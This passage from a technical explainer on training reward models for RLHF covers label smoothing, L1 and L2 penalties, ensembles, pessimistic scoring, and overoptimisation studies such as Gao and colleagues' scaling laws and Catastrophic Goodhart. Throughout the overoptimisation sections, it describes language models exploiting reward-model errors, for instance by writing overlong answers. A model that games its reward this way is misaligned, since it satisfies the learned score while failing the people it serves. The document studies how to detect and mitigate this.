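In a reward dataset, almost every output is as rare as option 3. When outputs share parameters, however, the model can overfit to rare kinds of difference between outputs rather than to rare outputs. For example, if only one pair in the dataset has an answer that contains a poem, that pair's label alone determines the weight on poems.

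### Why developers often stop after one epoch

While training InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers noticed that the reward model's loss on test data could rise after the first epoch (one pass through the training data). Many developers have since trained reward models for only one epoch.

The test loss can rise even if the model ranks new pairs as well as before. Suppose the better answer wins 73% of comparisons between similar pairs. A model that predicts 73% has an average loss of 0.58, and one that predicts 99% has an average loss of 1.25, although both pick the same winner. Training for more epochs tends to push predictions towards certainty, because the loss on a training pair keeps falling as its score gap grows.

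Zhu and colleagues explain why stopping early helps by analysing a single training step. If all scores start equal, one step on the whole dataset changes each option's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. Suppose option 1 beat option 2 in 731 of 1,000 comparisons and lost a single, mislabelled comparison to option 3. The differences are 461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and 1 for option 3. Option 1 gets the highest score, and the wrong label has hardly any effect.

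The same holds for shared weights. The first step from $w=0$ gives

$$w=\frac{\eta}{2n}\sum_k z_k,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $z_k$ is the winner's features minus the loser's in comparison $k$. A feature gets a large weight only if it favours the winner in many comparisons. An actual epoch consists of many small steps, so this is only a rough guide to it.

Stopping after one epoch is a convention, but some recent work trains for longer. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes reward models with 2 and 9 billion parameters trained for two epochs, with an extra loss term to discourage reliance on superficial features. Accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions rose by more than 4% for both sizes.

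### Softening the labels during training

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy, iterative data smoothing, that changes the labels as well as the model. Let the current label for comparison $k$ be $y_k$, the probability that the recorded winner is the better output, and let $g_k$ be the winner's predicted lead.

1. Set every $y_k$ to 1.
2. Train the model for an epoch on the loss $-y_k\log\sigma(g_k)-(1-y_k)\log\sigma(-g_k)$.
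3. Move each label towards the model's prediction by setting $y_k$ to $(1-\beta)\,y_k+\beta\,\sigma(g_k)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss on held-out data stops improving.

In the experiments with language models, $\beta$ was 0.7. If the model gives the recorded winner a 60% chance after the first epoch, the label falls from 1 to 0.72. If the model gives it only a 20% chance, the label falls to 0.44 and slightly favours the recorded loser. The method can therefore correct a wrong label, but it can also make a correct label wrong if the model is mistaken.

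For a score that is linear in fixed features, the method turns out to be a ridge penalty in disguise. In the limit of small steps, the weights and the labels both change in proportion to $y_k-\sigma(g_k)$. Adding up all the changes from $w=0$ gives a final weight vector that satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_k\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot z_k)\big)\,z_k=\frac{\beta}{\eta}\,w .$$

This is exactly the condition for minimising the average loss plus $\lambda\sum_j w_j^2$, with $\lambda=\beta/(2\eta)$. Slower label changes therefore mean a weaker penalty.

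The three-option example is a special case in which each option has its own feature. With $\beta/\eta=0.02$ and a wrong label for option 3, the scores of options 1, 2 and 3 settle at 0.46, −0.49 and 0.03. The fitted chance that option 1 beats option 2 is 72%, close to the true 73%. Option 3 stays near its starting point, and would have ended at −0.02 if it had lost. The method limits overfitting on rare outputs by keeping their scores near the average, but this puts option 3 well above option 2, which is equally good.

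If each comparison keeps its own label, as the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues specifies, the scores settle at the ridge solution. Zhu and colleagues state instead that all scores eventually become equal, so training has to stop before then. However, their proof uses one soft label for all comparisons of a pair, whichever option won.

The equivalence no longer holds when training also changes the embedding, as it did in the main experiments. These experiments trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on prompts and responses from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, with labels simulated by a 6-billion-parameter reward model. With ordinary training, the test loss began to rise after one or two epochs, while with smoothing it fell until it levelled off.

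They also trained a language model against the best version of each reward model. With the ordinary reward models, the true score started to fall after a few thousand steps, but with the smoothed ones it kept rising. On a second dataset, of summaries, the accuracy of the ordinary reward models barely dropped with more epochs, yet the language models trained against them still did clearly worse.

The simulated labels contained only random errors, which smoothing is well suited to correct. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in human judgements may also cause overfitting. If most annotators favour long answers, the model will learn to score them higher, and smoothing will then weaken the labels that contradict this preference.

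### The L2 penalty as a prior

Developers can also apply the ridge penalty, or L2 penalty, directly to the weights. The penalty acts as a prior, an assumption made before seeing any comparisons, as Fang and colleagues describe for separate scores. If $\lambda\sum_j w_j^2$ is added to the summed loss, the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/(2\lambda)$.

The penalty matters most where data are scarce. In the earlier example, answers with a citation won 73 of 100 comparisons, which gave a weight of 0.99. Setting $\lambda=1$ lowers that weight only to 0.90. But if a feature differs between the answers in just one pair, and the winner has it, the penalty reduces its weight from infinity to 0.22. The penalty rarely makes a weight exactly zero, so with thousands of irrelevant features, many small errors remain and can together distort the score.

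### Keeping only a few weights

An L1 penalty adds $\lambda_1\sum_j|w_j|$ to the average loss and can set weights to exactly zero. The gradient of an L2 penalty shrinks as a weight approaches zero, whereas the gradient of an L1 penalty has magnitude $\lambda_1$ for any nonzero weight. A weight therefore stays at zero unless the gradient of the average loss over the comparisons is larger than $\lambda_1$ in magnitude for that weight.

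With 800 comparisons and $\lambda_1=0.5/\sqrt{800}\approx0.018$, each win for answers with some feature initially pushes the feature's weight up by one half, and each loss pushes it down by the same amount. For a feature to get any weight, the total push has to exceed $800\lambda_1=14.1$, so wins must outnumber losses by at least 29. A feature that appears in only one pair therefore gets no weight. Citing a source, with 73 wins and 27 losses, passes the threshold, but the penalty shrinks its weight from 0.99 to 0.36. The penalty thus removes rare features but also leads to underestimates of real effects.

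Yao and colleagues work out how much this can reduce the number of comparisons needed. They assume that the true weight vector is $k$-sparse, meaning that at most $k$ of its $d$ entries are non-zero, because people often base decisions on a few factors. For example, a person choosing a phone may care about its price and camera but not where it was made.

They measure the mean squared error in the score gaps of the compared pairs. Without sparsity, the best rate any method can guarantee is $d/n$. With a $k$-sparse weight vector it becomes

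$$\frac{k}{n}\log\frac{d}{k}.$$

The factor $k$ reflects the number of weights to estimate, and the logarithm reflects the need to identify which weights are non-zero. For $d=2{,}048$ and $k=92$, there are more than $10^{161}$ possible sets of non-zero weights. Fitting every set and keeping the best would achieve this rate, but no computer could do it. The L1 penalty is a practical substitute that doesn't require knowing $k$.

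Yao and colleagues prove two guarantees for it. The slow rate, $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, requires few assumptions about the features beyond a limit on their size. The fast rate, $k\log d/n$, requires the comparisons to distinguish the relevant features. Formally, any change $v$ to the weights that is concentrated on at most $k$ features must produce a mean squared change in the score gaps of at least half the squared length of $v$. Here, "concentrated" means that the absolute changes to the other weights add up to at most three times those on the $k$ features.

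Near-duplicate features violate this condition. Suppose the differences in two features each have a mean square of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives $v$ a squared length of 2, so the condition requires the mean squared change in the score gaps to be at least 1. The actual value is $2-2\times0.95=0.1$.

The next table gives the rates for 800 comparisons, ignoring constants.

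| Method | Rate | Value for $d=2{,}048$, $k=92$, $n=800$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, no sparsity | $d/n$ | 2.56 |
| Best possible with sparsity | $(k/n)\log(d/k)$ | 0.36 |
| L1 penalty, fast rate | $k\log d/n$ | 0.88 |
| L1 penalty, slow rate | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 0.94 |

Sparsity could therefore reduce the error about sevenfold, but the guarantee for the L1 penalty covers only roughly a threefold reduction. The constants in the guarantee are also too large for it to be informative here. With the values Yao and colleagues give for a Bradley-Terry model whose score gaps never exceed 1, the full bound is over 6,500, although the squared error can't exceed 4.

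The theory also shows how to set the penalty. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with preference but differs by 1 between the two outputs in each of $n$ comparisons. Wins minus losses for the output with the higher value will vary by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt n$. To suppress this chance association, the penalty must grow as $\sqrt n$ if the loss is summed over comparisons, or shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ if it is averaged. With $d$ features, the penalty needs a further factor of about $\sqrt{\log d}$ to cover the strongest chance association. In simulations with 100 features and 10 to 100,000 comparisons, the best penalty on the average loss followed $1/\sqrt n$.

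### Does sparsity explain the gains in accuracy?

Yao and colleagues obtained the gain of at least 3% with a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, mentioned earlier, using an untuned L1 penalty of $0.5/\sqrt n$. On two preference datasets, between 4.2% and 7.5% of the fitted heads' 2,048 weights were nonzero. On the first dataset, about 92 weights were nonzero with 800 comparisons and 154 with 3,200. The rise suggests that some weights set to zero in the 800-comparison fit matter a little, so the true weight vector is probably only approximately sparse.

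The baseline had no L1 penalty, and the alternatives did not include a well-tuned L2 penalty. With fewer comparisons than features, the weights that fit best without a penalty are usually infinite, so almost any penalty might have helped. The runs did use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, much as an L2 penalty does. But with their learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and decay of 0.1, weight decay in the usual optimiser would shrink the weights by less than 1% over a whole run.

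The 0.9% gain with full fine-tuning is less certain. Averages for language models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters rose by 0.8 to 1.3 points, but these gains compare the baseline with the best of 13 penalty strengths. If each average had a standard error of 0.3 points, the best of 13 equally good settings would appear about 0.5 points better by chance. The penalty did help over a wide range of strengths, so a small real effect is plausible. However, training the whole model makes the penalty easy to bypass, since the earlier layers can double the features while the head halves its weights.

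A more basic objection is that sparsity depends on the embedding's coordinate system. Suppose only one of 2,048 weights is non-zero and equals 1. Rotating the embedding can make every weight $1/\sqrt{2048}\approx0.022$. As with the rotated basis in the previous section, every score stays the same, and so does the L2 penalty. But $k$ rises from 1 to 2,048, and the sum of absolute weights rises from 1 to 45. The theory would then predict no saving, although the preferences are the same.

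People's reasons may not correspond to the individual numbers in a language model's embedding. One could test this by rotating the embeddings at random and fitting the penalised head again. If the penalty improved accuracy as much as it did without the rotation, the benefit would come from shrinkage in general. The features of a sparse autoencoder may suit an L1 penalty better, because few of them are active at once.

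*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a related approach in which the model learns its own sparse, non-negative factors for each output and estimates how uncertain they are. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, this reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.488 to 0.123, so length accounted for 1.5% of the variation in scores instead of 24%.

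### Limits on the scores themselves

Label smoothing limits the score gaps instead of the weights. It replaces every label of 1 with a slightly lower number, such as 0.9. With a label of 0.9, the loss on a comparison is lowest at a gap of $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx2.2$ instead of infinity. This guards against noisy labels, but it treats all comparisons alike. Iterative data smoothing instead adjusts each label separately. If people almost always prefer one kind of answer, label smoothing makes the model underestimate that preference.

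Another penalty keeps the average score of each pair near zero by adding a multiple of $(r_w+r_l)^2$ to the loss, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the winner and the loser. This settles the constant that comparisons within a prompt leave open, but it does not limit the gap. Scores of 50 and −50 incur no penalty. Penalising the two squared scores separately would limit both, because

$$r_w^2+r_l^2=\tfrac12(r_w+r_l)^2+\tfrac12(r_w-r_l)^2 .$$

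The penalty on the sum also pulls every pair towards the same average reward, even if one prompt has two excellent answers and another has two terrible ones.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, tested this penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model that scores answers about images and text. They tried strengths up to 0.1 and left the penalty out of their default recipe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many regularisation techniques appear in the literature but are dropped in the next generation of models, often because they stabilised experiments that researchers could later simplify.

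A penalty can also discourage score differences between outputs that should score the same. *reWordBench* (2025) describes reward models trained to give similar scores to an output and a paraphrase of it. Their accuracy dropped less when test inputs changed, even in ways unlike paraphrasing. A language model judge also preferred the responses these reward models selected.

For a linear score, a squared penalty on the difference between paraphrases' scores acts like an L2 penalty only on the directions in which paraphrases differ. It reduces the number of directions that the comparisons have to determine, but doesn't limit the weights in other directions. A paraphrase may also change something people value, such as politeness or clarity, and the penalty would then make the score less sensitive to that quality.

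### Protecting the embedding

Fine-tuning can damage features that the language model learned in pretraining. Developers usually replace the layer that predicts the next word with a new head whose weights $w$ start at random values. For a linear head, the first training steps push the winner's embedding in the direction of $w$ and the loser's in the opposite direction, so the embeddings start to change along a random direction before the head has learned anything.

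Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original word-prediction layer alongside the new head. Training minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{text}},$$

where $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $L_{\text{text}}$ falls as the model gives the preferred response a higher probability. Both layers read the same embedding, so it has to remain useful for writing text. The method needs no additional data or second reward model. It is the text-generating method mentioned earlier that did well with only 40,000 comparisons.

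Yang and colleagues compared it with several alternatives using Gemma 2B. The table gives accuracy on data similar to the training data and on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The margin method subtracts a set amount from the gap between the winner's and loser's scores in the loss, so the model has to separate them more widely.

| Method | Familiar data, 400,000 comparisons | Familiar data, 40,000 | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 |
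|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, trained head | 63.8 | 63.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| Fine-tuning, no regularisation | 72.1 | 68.8 | 73.4 | 70.3 |
| Margin | 72.0 | 69.6 | 75.0 | 69.8 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 | 68.5 | 72.1 | 68.8 |
| Ensemble of three models | 72.8 | 69.9 | 76.8 | 72.2 |
| Text-generation loss | 73.2 | 71.5 | 79.8 | 78.7 |

The text-generation loss helped most on unfamiliar data, as expected if it works by preserving general features. When the number of comparisons was cut to a tenth, the model trained with this loss dropped 1.1 points on HHH-Alignment, compared with 3.1 for the model fine-tuned without regularisation. The frozen model did not improve with ten times as many comparisons, which suggests that its features limited its performance. Training the embedding with the text-generation loss therefore worked better than freezing it or fine-tuning it without regularisation.

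The ranking of the other methods is less stable. On RewardBench, with 40,000 comparisons, label smoothing raised the average score of a Mistral 7B reward model from 68.2 to 72.1 but lowered that of Gemma 2B from 64.5 to 61.1. The text-generation loss raised both models' scores, to 78.4 for Mistral and 66.8 for Gemma. Much of the variation comes from the reasoning questions, where the Mistral scores ranged from 43.6 to 82.5 depending on the method. With 400,000 comparisons and Gemma 2B, the ensemble and the text-generation loss scored almost the same, at 71.0 and 70.8.

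Yang and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the labels in a set of 20,000 comparisons, since human preference data typically contain 20% to 30% noise. They then used each reward model to choose among responses and to train a language model. Most of the alternatives did much worse than they had with clean labels, but the text-generation loss still gave good results. An embedding that must also predict text has less freedom to change in ways that fit wrong labels, although the loss doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

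These tests used models with up to 7 billion parameters, mostly trained with adapters. In a larger run, Yang and colleagues fully fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for one epoch. The resulting reward model scored 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for an existing one built from the same language model and data.

### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and usually averages the results. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the models, such as those due to random starting weights or the order of the training data. If $M$ models have errors with variance $v$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$, their average has an error variance of

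$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

With $\rho=0.5$, averaging three models reduces the variance by a third, and adding more can never reduce it by more than half. Models trained on the same comparisons share any errors in them. In the three-option example, every model would be trained on the same wrong label and push option 3's score towards infinity, so their average would diverge too. Training each model on a different random sample of the comparisons would make their errors less alike, though some samples would then be missing a rare but correct label.

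*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reviews work on ensembles and concludes that they reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it, because they add no information about unfamiliar responses. Its own reward model uses the text-generation loss instead of an ensemble. Some ensembles take the lowest score or subtract a penalty when members disagree. The next section covers these methods because they are ways of choosing outputs cautiously.

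Three models take three times as much computation to train and to use. Averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models into a single model removes the extra computation for scoring but not for training, so *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* leaves this method out of its comparison.

### Finding out which failure is present

Simple checks can help a developer choose among these methods.

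| Failure | Possible sign | Methods aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | Annotators often disagree when they judge the same pair | One epoch, label smoothing, iterative data smoothing |
| Rare outputs or differences | Removing a few comparisons changes some scores a lot | L2 penalty, iterative data smoothing |
| Too many directions | Heads fitted to separate halves of the data score new outputs differently | L1 penalty, L2 penalty, paraphrase penalty |
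| Drifting embeddings | Fine-tuning improves accuracy on familiar data but not on unfamiliar data | Text-generation loss, frozen embedding |

An ensemble can help with any of the four insofar as its members make different errors. If most annotators prefer long answers, that preference would show none of these signs, because the labels would be consistent and common.

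## How well do the scores hold up on outputs nobody compared?

A shared reward function gives a score to any output, as Fang and colleagues point out, even if nobody has compared it with anything. How far a developer can trust that score depends on where the output came from. Three kinds of test measure this:

- Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training data, with the same language models, similar prompts and the same annotators. The convergence theorem and the error rate of $d/n$ describe performance on these pairs.
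- Transfer pairs come from other language models or cover other subjects. RewardBench is a test of this kind for most reward models.
- Selected outputs are those that the reward model itself scored highly, either in best-of-N sampling or while training a language model.

The hardest test for a reward model is scoring outputs that were selected for their high scores. Test pairs chosen without looking at the scores include both overrated and underrated outputs, but selecting by score favours the overrated ones. The top response out of many usually ranks first partly because it is excellent and partly because the reward model overrates it.

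### The best of 500 responses

Suppose the true scores $r$ of the responses to a prompt follow a standard normal distribution. The learned score is $s=r+e$, where the error $e$ is also standard normal and independent of $r$. This reward model puts 75% of random pairs in the right order.

A developer now draws 500 responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score. The highest of 500 standard normal numbers averages 3.04. Learned scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the highest learned score averages $3.04\times\sqrt2\approx4.3$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the true score behind it. When both averages are zero, it is

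$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid s]=s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r)}{\operatorname{Var}(r)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}=\frac s2 .$$

The chosen response therefore has a true score of about 2.15. Half of its learned score is error, even though the errors average zero across all 500 responses. With a perfect reward model, the chosen response would have had a true score of 3.04.

Halving every learned score would make the prediction accurate, but the developer would still choose the same response. With errors like these, drawing more responses at least never hurts, because the true score keeps rising with the learned one, at half the rate.

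### Rare but very large errors

Now suppose one response in 1,000 also contains a quirk, such as an odd phrase, that adds 10 points to the learned score and nothing to the true score. The table shows the average result of choosing the response with the highest learned score.

| Responses drawn | Learned score, no quirks | True score, no quirks | True score, with quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
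| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 500 | 4.29 | 2.15 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

With 500 responses, there is a 39% chance that at least one has the quirk. A response with the quirk is almost always chosen, but its true score is close to average. Beyond a few hundred responses, drawing more makes the result worse. This is called overoptimisation, where selecting more strongly on the learned score lowers the true score of the chosen outputs.

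All the quirks in this example are the same size. With tens of thousands of responses, several would have the quirk, the best of those would be selected, and the true score would recover somewhat. If the errors have no typical maximum size, selecting from more responses keeps turning up larger ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses this case, in which the errors are heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$, with $t > 0$, as $x$ grows. A normal distribution is not heavy-tailed, because its tail shrinks faster than these exponentials.

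They prove that if the errors are independent of the true scores, slightly more than heavy-tailed, and have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true scores, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[r\mid r+e\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[r].$$

A learned score is the true score plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, choosing outputs with ever higher learned scores eventually does no better than choosing at random, because an extremely high learned score most likely combines an enormous error with an ordinary true score. If the errors are independent of the true scores and have sufficiently light tails, the true score of the chosen outputs rises without limit, provided that true scores have no upper bound.

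A similar problem can arise when a developer trains a language model against the reward model. Training usually includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original language model,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities that the trained and the original model give to output $x$. Developers hope that this keeps the language model among outputs that the reward model scores reliably. But suppose the learned scores are heavy-tailed, and training raises the total probability of outputs scoring above $t$ to $c/t$. The average learned score then rises by about $c$ or more, while the divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows. Nearly all outputs stay as they were, so the true score hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues prove only that such language models exist, and ordinary training may not find them.

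They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on text written by a chatbot, but the results on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. In a search for strings that it overrated, the highest score was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. That string was so improbable that a language model producing it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13 and would gain about 0.02 points on average.

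Kwa and colleagues conclude that the two models' errors are probably light-tailed, but they measured the tails of the scores, which are only indirect evidence about the errors. The reassuring result also requires errors to be independent of true scores, and they doubt that real errors are.

### Directions that the comparisons rarely varied

Shared parameters give outputs with similar features similar errors, so we can work out where large errors are likely. For a linear reward with true weights $w$ and estimated weights $\hat w$, the error in a predicted score gap is $z\cdot(\hat w-w)$, where $z$ is the feature difference. Let $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_k z_kz_k^\top$ summarise the differences in the compared pairs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

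$$|z\cdot(\hat w-w)|\;\le\;\sqrt{(\hat w-w)^\top\Sigma(\hat w-w)}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}.$$

The first factor is the same for every output. In their analysis of pairwise and K-wise comparisons, Zhu and colleagues bound it by a constant times $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The second factor depends on the new outputs. If $v_1,\dots,v_d$ are the principal directions of $\Sigma$, at right angles and of length 1, and $\lambda_j$ is the mean squared difference along $v_j$ among the compared pairs, then

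$$z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z=\sum_{j=1}^d\frac{(z\cdot v_j)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Suppose the compared answers have a mean squared difference of 1 in correctness but only 0.01 in humour. A new pair that differs by one unit in humour has ten times the uncertainty of a pair that differs by one unit in correctness. Uncertainty grows in proportion to distance, so a pair five units apart in humour is five times as uncertain as a pair one unit apart.

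Testing on held-out pairs rarely reveals this problem, because those pairs differ in humour as rarely as the training pairs do. The problem appears when outputs are selected for high scores. If chance has made the estimated weight on humour too high, a language model trained against the reward model will learn to write funnier answers. Training pushes the model towards features with overestimated weights, and the largest overestimates tend to occur where the comparisons gave the least information.

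### Subtracting the uncertainty

Zhu and colleagues recommend pessimism, which means marking down outputs that the comparisons cover poorly. For a linear reward, a pessimistic score takes the form

$$\hat w\cdot(x-x_0)\;-\;c\,\sqrt{(x-x_0)^\top H^{-1}(x-x_0)},$$

where $x_0$ is a reference point and $H$ is the information matrix from earlier sections. The square root is the standard error of the score relative to the reference, and $c$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose a plain answer scores 1.0 with a standard error of 0.2, and a funny one scores 1.5 with a standard error of 1.0. With $c=2$, their pessimistic scores are 0.6 and −0.5, so the plain answer wins.

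Zhu and colleagues prove that if the comparisons cover the features of good answers well enough, the loss from pessimistic selection shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. Choosing the highest fitted score has no such guarantee, because they construct cases in which it loses at least 0.1 points on average, no matter how many comparisons there are.

Pessimism sometimes makes the system reject a better answer. If the funny answer really is worth 1.5, the cautious choice is worth half a point less, and the system will also reject other good answers that are unlike those in the data. Because it doesn't use the funny answer, it gets no feedback that would reveal the mistake. Active selection instead seeks out uncertain answers like this one and sends them to annotators.

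Large networks don't have a fixed feature list to calculate $H$ from, so some developers train several reward models and use their disagreement instead. They may subtract a penalty that grows with the disagreement, or use the lowest score. Suppose three models give a familiar answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points, and an unfamiliar one 0.2, 1.6 and 3.0. The unfamiliar answer has the higher average, 1.6 to 1.0, but the familiar one has the higher minimum. This method fails if all three models overrate the same thing, because they then agree.

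A pessimistic method can also replace plain best-of-N sampling. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N can fall short of the best achievable result, while a method that penalises large departures from the original language model's probabilities can reach it. That result is still limited by the reward model's mean squared error and by how often the original language model writes good responses.

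### The rise and fall of the true score

Measuring overoptimisation takes a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised responses against each smaller model and scored the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

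The true score first rose and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. With $d$ now standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, two formulas fit the true score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

$\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the later decline, and both differ between the two methods. For best-of-N, the true score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is 5.2 for 500 responses and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it with 60,000.

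Independent normal errors cannot produce this decline, since they only make the true score rise more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to outputs moving away from those in the training data. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the true score reached at a given divergence. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

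### Changing only the parameters or only the comparisons

In the same study, larger reward models showed less overoptimisation when trained on 90,000 comparisons with the language model's size held fixed. Adding comparisons while keeping the reward model at 12 million parameters also improved the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted little better than chance. Training for four epochs instead of one made no difference, but one epoch on four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

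Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of more comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards and trained smaller models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then tested the smaller models on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the largest gain in true reward that best-of-$N$ achieved at any $N$.

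This peak gain closely followed $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a formula based on $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for one based on $M$. A formula based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to tell which of the two fits better. For the larger reward models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better when the labels had no noise. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

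Under this formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons adds $1.02\,b$ to the peak gain. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would add only $0.79\,b$. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs, so their smallest dataset had only two prompts. Spreading the same number of comparisons over more prompts might give a different curve.

They derive the formula from a simplified model in which true scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt, the gain is at most

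$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of them suitable, and the best of $m$ normal scores is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average. The formula implies that a developer with more comparisons can afford more selection, with $K$ growing like $\log M$. In best-of-N sampling, $K$ is roughly $\log N-1$, so $N$ can grow as a power of $M$.

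However, this model leaves out the effect of sharing parameters. It treats every response outside the comparisons as average, but all the test responses in the experiment were new, so the whole gain came from generalisation. The good fit is therefore better evidence that the formula summarises the data than that its derivation is right. The peak is also optimistic, because finding the best $N$ requires the true scores.

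Making reward models larger may also stop improving them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies one method to language models of four sizes. The method predicts a probability for each possible rating. The table gives accuracy on three benchmarks. The average excludes the original RewardBench because its test material is known to have leaked into training data.

| Parameters | Human preferences (PPE) | Correctness (PPE) | RMB | Average |
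|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 61.1 | 61.3 | 71.5 | 64.6 |
| 14 billion | 63.0 | 64.3 | 73.8 | 67.0 |
| 32 billion | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 68.5 |
| 72 billion | 65.1 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 67.6 |

The largest model predicted human preferences best but did worse than the 32-billion-parameter model on the other two tests. The drop in the average is small and may be due to chance. These are transfer tests, so they don't show which size would best withstand selection.

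None of these three studies varied the number of attributes. Go and colleagues' attribute models beat conventional reward models at choosing the best of 16 responses, but 16 is too few to show whether attributes delay the decline that Gao and colleagues found.

### Length and other shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with quality in the training data but not in general. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example, and report that optimised language models in other experiments wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

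Suppose an answer of $L$ hundred words is worth $2L-L^2/4$ points, so the ideal length is 400 words. All the training answers have 100, 200 or 300 words, and annotators make 1,000 comparisons, divided equally among the three possible pairs of lengths. A score that is linear in length, fitted to these comparisons, gets a weight of about 1 point per hundred words. It ranks every held-out pair correctly, because longer answers are better within this range. But it puts a 1,000-word answer about 9 points above a 100-word one, when the longer answer is worth 6.75 points less.

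Pessimism barely helps here. The standard error of the 9-point gap is only 0.55, because the calculation assumes that the straight line continues. Comparing more short answers would make it even smaller. If the developer adds $L^2$ as a second feature, the standard error rises to 5.5, which correctly reflects how little we can learn from the data about 1,000-word answers. The reliability of the uncertainty estimate therefore depends on the features used to calculate it.

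Length can also mislead within the training range. Gao and colleagues describe a case in which informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model learns to favour length. Selecting answers by its scores then yields ones that are longer without being more informative.

Correcting for length alone may not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and similar methods, which use no separate reward model. A length correction changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller language models, and those allowed less divergence, relied more heavily on length. Reward models can also use style as a shortcut, and the hard part of RM-Bench tests for this.

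### Do benchmarks predict the result of selection?

Running a benchmark takes much less compute than training a language model, so developers would like to use benchmark scores to choose a reward model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which reduces the risk of contamination. In most areas, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four.

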